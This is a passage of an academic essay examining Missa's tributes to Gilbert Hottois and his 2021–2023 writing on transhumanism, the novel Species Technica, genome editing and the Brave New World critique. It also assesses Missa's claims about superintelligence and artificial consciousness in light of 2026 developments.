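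In 2013, however, Missa called transhumanism a technoscientific utopia and a "religion of progress". He sorted the participants in the debate into bioconservatives, transhumanists and liberals. The liberals, such as Jonathan Glover and Ronald Dworkin, would leave enhancement largely to individual choice but do not share the transhumanists' utopian and almost religious enthusiasm. Hottois, who was cautious and disliked utopias, would have been closer to the liberals in this scheme. To call him a transhumanist in the tributes, Missa has to widen the term so that it no longer implies utopianism. He does not mention the change, and the 2021 article still describes transhumanism as a technoscientific utopia a few pages before it praises the modest kind.

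So we can safely say that Missa considers Hottois a transhumanist thinker, takes the long-term perspective, and believes that some transformation of human beings is very likely. He repeats the case for a modest transhumanism with evident approval, and in the eulogy he mostly does not attribute it to Hottois. The wager on anthropotechnics is Hottois's alone, and Missa cites it as evidence about Hottois without saying whether he would make the same wager.

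### The philosopher and the cyborg

Missa's reading of the novel *Species Technica* is a good test of his sympathy for Hottois's ideas, because the plot goes badly for a man who holds them. The hero, André Gillian, has written a book cautiously favourable to research on using technology to surpass the human. The director of a biocybernetics institute in Andalusia admires it and invites him to lecture. Meanwhile, Gillian's wife and son have disappeared, and he blames the Anarchecs, terrorist groups hostile to technoscience.

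The institute belongs to a network run by the Technoscients, who experiment on human beings and combine them with machines. Their secret project, "Son of Man", is a "mosaic cyborg", a network of computers coupled to human nerve tissue. It is supposed to work out the instructions for the posthuman, to which humanity can then give way. Gillian discovers that the project's director, Spinrad, was behind the kidnapping and has done him the "honour" of building his son's brain into the machine. Gillian tries to destroy it, but Spinrad's men capture him and drive him mad by technical means.

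Hottois denied that the novel was autobiographical. Missa nevertheless calls Gillian Hottois's double, and there is good evidence for this. The theses in Gillian's opening lecture match those in Hottois's books. Gillian's book is also called *Species Technica*, and Hottois pointed out that it shares its initials with *Le signe et la technique*. Gillian's friend Jauret, who defends an ethics of human limits, is modelled on Hottois's thesis supervisor, Jean Paumen.

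Gillian, however, tells his audience that someone, somewhere, will always try everything that is possible, and that this is a good thing. He says he leans that way because he fears that people conserve man too well, until he dries up or rots. Missa notes that Gillian is more virulent than Hottois. They also differ in doctrine, since in 1984 Hottois rejected the policy of trying everything.

Missa then writes that Hottois fights "bioconservative dogmatism" in more careful terms than Gillian but with the same force. The phrase is Missa's own, and it is the clearest sign in these texts of which side he is on. His evidence for this claim about Hottois is mixed. He says that Hottois, like Gillian, is "rather favourable" to research on surpassing the human, but he takes those words from the novel, so they cannot show that Hottois agrees with the character. The *Dialogue* supports him better, because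 there Hottois writes in his own name that the growth of technoscientific knowledge and power is "emancipating and therefore positive". The word "dogmatism" fits someone who treats human nature as untouchable whatever the consequences, but not Besnier, who gives a reason for his refusal, or the worries about health and social justice that Missa himself lists among the bioconservatives' concerns in 2013.

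The plot counts against Gillian's view more than Missa allows. Spinrad is the someone, somewhere, who tries everything, and Gillian's child is his victim. In his lecture, Gillian had wondered whether good and evil still matter in a process meant to take us beyond *Homo sapiens*. Once he finds his son, he acts as though they do, and sets out to destroy the machine meant to create the posthuman. A transhumanist could reply that the crime is kidnapping and killing, not enhancement, and that a rule of consent would have prevented it. That is a fair defence of the movement, but not of Gillian's lecture, which approved of inventing the future "at any price". The ending also fits Hottois's view that technique is the other of language, since the Technoscients can act directly on Gillian's brain and so never refute him.

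Missa calls the ending tragic but does not weigh it against the hero's ideas. Both tributes end by calling Hottois "the theorist of the technological mutation of man", which is Gillian's title in the novel. The phrase appears there when Gillian wonders whether he was wrong to come to the institute in that role.

### Science fiction and the philosophers' examples

In a chapter for the 2009 volume on enhancement, which Missa discusses in Lassalas and Borges, Hottois took up Wittgenstein's remark that philosophers suffer from a one-sided diet of examples. He thought one frightening story, *Brave New World*, had too much influence on those who wrote about altering human beings, and named Hans Jonas, Francis Fukuyama, Jürgen Habermas and Tristram Engelhardt. He offered three other novels to correct this.

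Arthur C. Clarke's *Imperial Earth* deals with cloning. Robert Reed's *Black Milk* is narrated by a genetically enhanced boy. He and his friends, modified to different degrees, are mainly busy building a wooden hut in an old oak, and do not feel different from other children. In Michel Houellebecq's *The Possibility of an Island*, a sect clones a man called Daniel in the hope of making him immortal. Cloning does not transmit memories, so each new Daniel has to study and comment on the first Daniel's autobiography and his predecessors' commentaries.

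In a later book Hottois added Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix*, in which humanity has spread through space and split into many kinds. The Shapers alter themselves through genetics and psychological training, the Mechanists use prostheses, and the Preservationists reject techniques that threaten the human essence. The novel is useful because its colonies allow and forbid different techniques, so readers don't have a single posthuman future to accept or refuse.

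These stories can refute a claim that something must happen, for instance that a genetically designed child must see itself as a product, by describing a coherent case in which it does not. They are not evidence about what would happen. Reed's enhanced children feel ordinary because Reed wrote them that way. Hottois followed the writer Ben Bova in holding that science fiction shows many possible futures and does not predict one, and according to Missa it cannot replace risk assessment or bioethics.

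Hottois also wrote that science fiction can lead readers to the threshold of the posthuman, but that it would lose what makes a story intelligible if it claimed to cross it. The same limit applies to his own novel, which shows what a father loses because of the mosaic cyborg but tells readers nothing about what the life of the cyborg's successor would be worth.

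## Genetic engineering, artificial intelligence and the posthuman in Missa's 2023 chapter

Missa states his own views most clearly at the start of his chapter for Lassalas and Borges, before he turns to Hottois. He begins with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who names three great challenges for the twenty-first century: climate change, nuclear war, and the upheavals that bioengineering and artificial intelligence will cause. Harari thinks humanity can avoid the first two, but the third seems inescapable. Missa reports this view without arguing for it, and adds in his own name that the long-term transformations of the species are nevertheless unpredictable.

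In Missa's view, transhumanism can resemble classical humanism but differs in using new technologies as its means. These technologies open two routes to the posthuman. One is to change human beings through biotechnology, and the other is to create new forms of artificial life and consciousness through AI and robotics research. *La fiction instituante du transhumanisme* (2018), a conference paper on posthumanist imagery, makes a similar distinction between two leading figures. Nick Bostrom wants to use biotechnology for the well-being of all humanity, whereas the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil claims to be preparing a Singularity that would make the human species obsolete.

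The routes differ in whether the posthuman descends from humans, as a person with an edited genome does, or is only made by them, as an artificial mind is. Missa's division leaves little room for mixtures such as the cyborg of *Species Technica*, though he later quotes the lecture in which the novel's hero wonders whether the coming species will draw on both biology and cybernetics.

### Changing human beings

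In 1980 the French futurologist Joël de Rosnay, whose books Hottois had read as a young man, imagined a "genetic typewriter". Missa thinks CRISPR/Cas9 has fulfilled this prophecy. The tool uses a piece of RNA to guide a protein, Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA chosen by researchers, which the protein cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable a gene or take up a sequence that researchers supplied. An edit made in a very early embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

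Scientists and ethicists discussed the technique at a first international summit in Washington in 2015. Missa remarks that this did not stop the Chinese researcher He Jiankui from editing human embryos in 2018 to try to make them resistant to the AIDS virus. Missa passes no explicit judgement on the experiment, but concludes from it that biotechnology offers a glimpse of lasting changes to the body and the intellect.

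The example supports only part of that conclusion. He Jiankui targeted one gene connected with one infection, whereas intelligence depends on upbringing and a great many genes with small effects. But the case fits Missa's idea of enhancement medicine well, because He Jiankui aimed to give healthy children a resistance that most people lack. In *Édition du génome humain*, a doctoral thesis that Missa supervised, Ngaketcha Njafang (2021) asks whether CRISPR opens a transhumanist prospect. Missa also mentions the scientists George Church and Chris Mason, who have considered modifying future astronauts' genomes to protect them from the dangers of space.

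In the 2023 chapter, Missa himself expects biological change to be slow and unpredictable, a view he had attributed to Hottois in the 2021 article. He uses the same French words in the 2022 eulogy as in 2023, but as part of a summary of Hottois on the opacity of the future.

The wording suggests that the thought may have been Missa's from the start. The French sentence opens with "Quant au" ("as for") and refers to "the biological route". This makes sense in the 2023 chapter, where the sentence follows a remark on AI, but it is slightly odd in the eulogy, where Missa has not yet mentioned any other route. He may have written the sentence to compare the two routes and then reused it in his portrait of Hottois.

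De Rosnay foresaw something like genome editing decades in advance, which counts against the claim that the course of biological change is unpredictable. Missa could answer that de Rosnay foresaw a tool but could not have known how people would use it or what edited descendants would be like after many generations. More than thirty years passed between the typewriter image and CRISPR, which also supports the word "slow".

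### The reply to *Brave New World*

Some critics compare transhumanism to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state grows embryos in bottles and prepares each one for a caste. Missa rejects the comparison because Huxley described a totalitarian society practising a radical form of state eugenics, whereas transhumanists defend a technoscientific utopia based on their bet that people will freely choose enhancement. Missa does not say whether he expects that bet to succeed.

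This is a good answer to anyone who thinks enhancement must lead to dictatorship, but it does less to reassure a reader who dislikes the life Huxley's characters lead. Most of them are content because conditioning and a drug make them want what they already have. A free society could end up with something similar through millions of private purchases.

Choices can also be less free than they look. If most children in a school had a genetic advantage, parents who disliked the technique would still feel pressure to use it. Missa had conceded that legal doping would put similar pressure on athletes. The pressure could be worse outside sport, because people can leave competitive cycling more easily than the labour market.

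Money also limits choice. In the preface to the Institut Diderot's *L’avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), the philosopher Dominique Lecourt asks what will become of people who struggle to meet their basic needs and could never acquire an implant or "copyrighted" chromosomes. People who share the transhumanist spirit also raise such worries, and Hottois (2013) discusses their ethical, social and political objections in *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*.

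Missa notes in the 2023 chapter that transhumanists want everyone to benefit from a rational use of enhancement. Somebody would have to pay for that. If governments paid, they would have to decide which alterations to fund, and so would have some influence over the genetic make-up of their citizens. Funding a voluntary treatment is still very different from running Huxley's hatcheries, but the contrast between state control and private choice would be less sharp than Missa makes it.

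Missa's main example of the biological route is an experiment on embryos, which cannot choose, so the parents and the researcher chose for them. A transhumanist can reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that parents already make many decisions that shape a child for life. Jürgen Habermas, one of the philosophers whom Hottois thought too impressed by Huxley, considered genetic design different from upbringing because a child can later argue with its parents' teaching and reject it, but cannot do this with a gene they selected.

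Parents could reasonably presume a child's agreement to a genetic edit that safely gives resistance to a deadly virus, because almost any child would later be glad to have it. They could not presume agreement to an untested procedure with unknown side effects, or to a talent chosen to please the parents. The appeal to free choice therefore needs a rule about what parents may choose for a child, and Missa does not give one.

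Missa's 2021 version was more explicit about who chooses. After the reply to Huxley, he discussed Robert Reed's *Black Milk*, which he said illustrates "liberal eugenics" and the reproductive freedom that future generations will face. That freedom plainly belongs to parents. In 2023 he drops the phrase "liberal eugenics" and presents the point about *Black Milk* as Hottois's opinion rather than his own. The attribution of the sentence on slow biological change moved the other way, from Hottois to Missa.

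Missa writes that *1984* and *Brave New World* already anticipated the effects of technologies used in totalitarian countries, and that advances in AI, cyberspace and bioengineering multiply the means of observation and repression. He says that China under Xi Jinping, for example, is testing ways to reconstruct the shape of a face from a DNA sample to strengthen surveillance "worthy of Big Brother". He adds that Orwell and Huxley failed to foresee the arrival of the trans/posthuman in democratic and liberal societies.

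Missa's reply to the critics thus depends on the political system in which people use the technology. Someone could accept his reply for Belgium and still fear that an authoritarian government would use genome editing much as Huxley imagined. Missa gives no reason to think this impossible, and he does not discuss what would keep a liberal society liberal once its government had such tools.

### Artificial minds

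Missa names Vernor Vinge, Marvin Minsky and Kurzweil for the second route. He says that Kurzweil presents himself in *The Singularity Is Near* as the prophet of the Singularity, which Missa defines as a coming period of radical change caused by exponentially accelerating technological progress. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the later increases are far larger than the early ones. This is why believers in the Singularity expect the decisive change to come suddenly after a long and fairly quiet build-up.

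According to Missa, the Singularity presupposes artificial consciousness, a superintelligence that exceeds humans in every area of cognition, or both. Conscious robots would then take over from human beings and form a non-biological posthumanity as humanity's heir. Missa uses the French conditional here, which marks this as what others believe. He also simplifies Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines.

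Superintelligence concerns what a system can do, not whether it consciously experiences anything. An heir to humanity seems to need consciousness, because an unconscious superintelligence might displace humanity but could not enjoy what humanity had left behind. Missa's first literary illustration, Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, presents another outcome, in which vastly superior machines live alongside human beings without replacing them. Artificial "Minds" take care of everyday business and leave people free for culture and play.

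Missa explains that in *Citizen Cyborg*, the American sociologist James Hughes imagines a "cyborg citizenship" that would allow humans and artificial beings to live together peacefully. Missa comments that robots and AI systems have so far remained non-conscious artefacts. They lack the self-consciousness they would need to count as persons, and so to receive the citizenship Hughes "dreams" of granting them.

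According to the comment, an entity must be self-conscious to be a person, and must be a person to be a citizen. Missa states both conditions without defending them, and he may be applying Hughes's criteria. They could not apply to everyone, because newborn babies are citizens without being self-conscious. They are more plausible as a test for admitting artefacts, which have no human parents or community to give them a claim to citizenship.

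A machine might be able to suffer without any idea of itself, as many animals probably can. It would fail Missa's test for personhood but still have an interest in not being hurt. Missa does not discuss sentience apart from self-consciousness. The French journal Intellectica has published an exchange on artificial sentience, including a commentary by the philosopher Kathinka Evers whose title states that we must first understand sentience in animals.

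Missa thinks machines could already be companions. His example is CIMON 2, a spherical robot with voice sensors that respond to emotion, which reached the International Space Station in 2019 to help relieve astronauts' loneliness. The idea came from a 1940s science-fiction series in which a brain-shaped robot called Professor Simon assists an astronaut named Captain Future. The robot also reminds Missa of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A robot can evidently do CIMON's job without being conscious, but a machine that responds to people's emotions may lead them to believe it has emotions of its own.

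### Superintelligence and consciousness since 2023

Missa concludes that hypotheses about the AI route are "highly speculative". He writes that no empirical data support the idea that artificial consciousness or a superintelligence is about to be created, but he does not say that either is impossible. The corresponding passage of the 2021 article does not include this verdict. Other writing in French is also sceptical, such as Leroux and Larivée's *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, which critically examines the arguments for the Singularity.

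Missa also offers little evidence for the verdict. The book appeared in the second half of 2023, several months after GPT-4, but his technological examples stop at about 2019, and he assesses the state of AI without mentioning the language models that had changed the debate. He could have argued that the chatbots of 2023 were still far from superintelligence.

The claim that no empirical data point towards superintelligence is now out of date. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes two proofs by OpenAI's AI. One settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. The other shows that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human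 ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal is weaker evidence than the proofs because it shows what the company's leaders expect, not what their systems can do. Success in mathematics does not establish superintelligence as Missa defines it, which requires superiority in every area of cognition, but it is empirical evidence pointing that way.

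None of this settles the claim about consciousness, because a proof is equally valid whether or not the system that found it experiences anything. The French novelist Loïc Hecht illustrates the difference between ability and consciousness in *IA quelqu'un ?* (2026). He writes that ChatGPT outclasses us in nearly every cognitive task imaginable, but that at first he noticed nothing in its voice to suggest an entity behind the interface. Later, during a long conversation, he felt the same vertigo as Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient.

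Such an experience is poor evidence of consciousness. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings, so they can convincingly confide feelings whether or not they have any. Their denials of consciousness also come from training, which makes it hard to show that they are not conscious. Missa's claim that nothing pointed to imminent artificial consciousness therefore remains defensible, but his stronger claim that existing AI systems are non-conscious artefacts needs more argument than he gave.

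Missa appears to have published nothing further on AI, its risks or its regulation. Quantin reports that Missa discusses doping in the 2026 *Figaro* interview.
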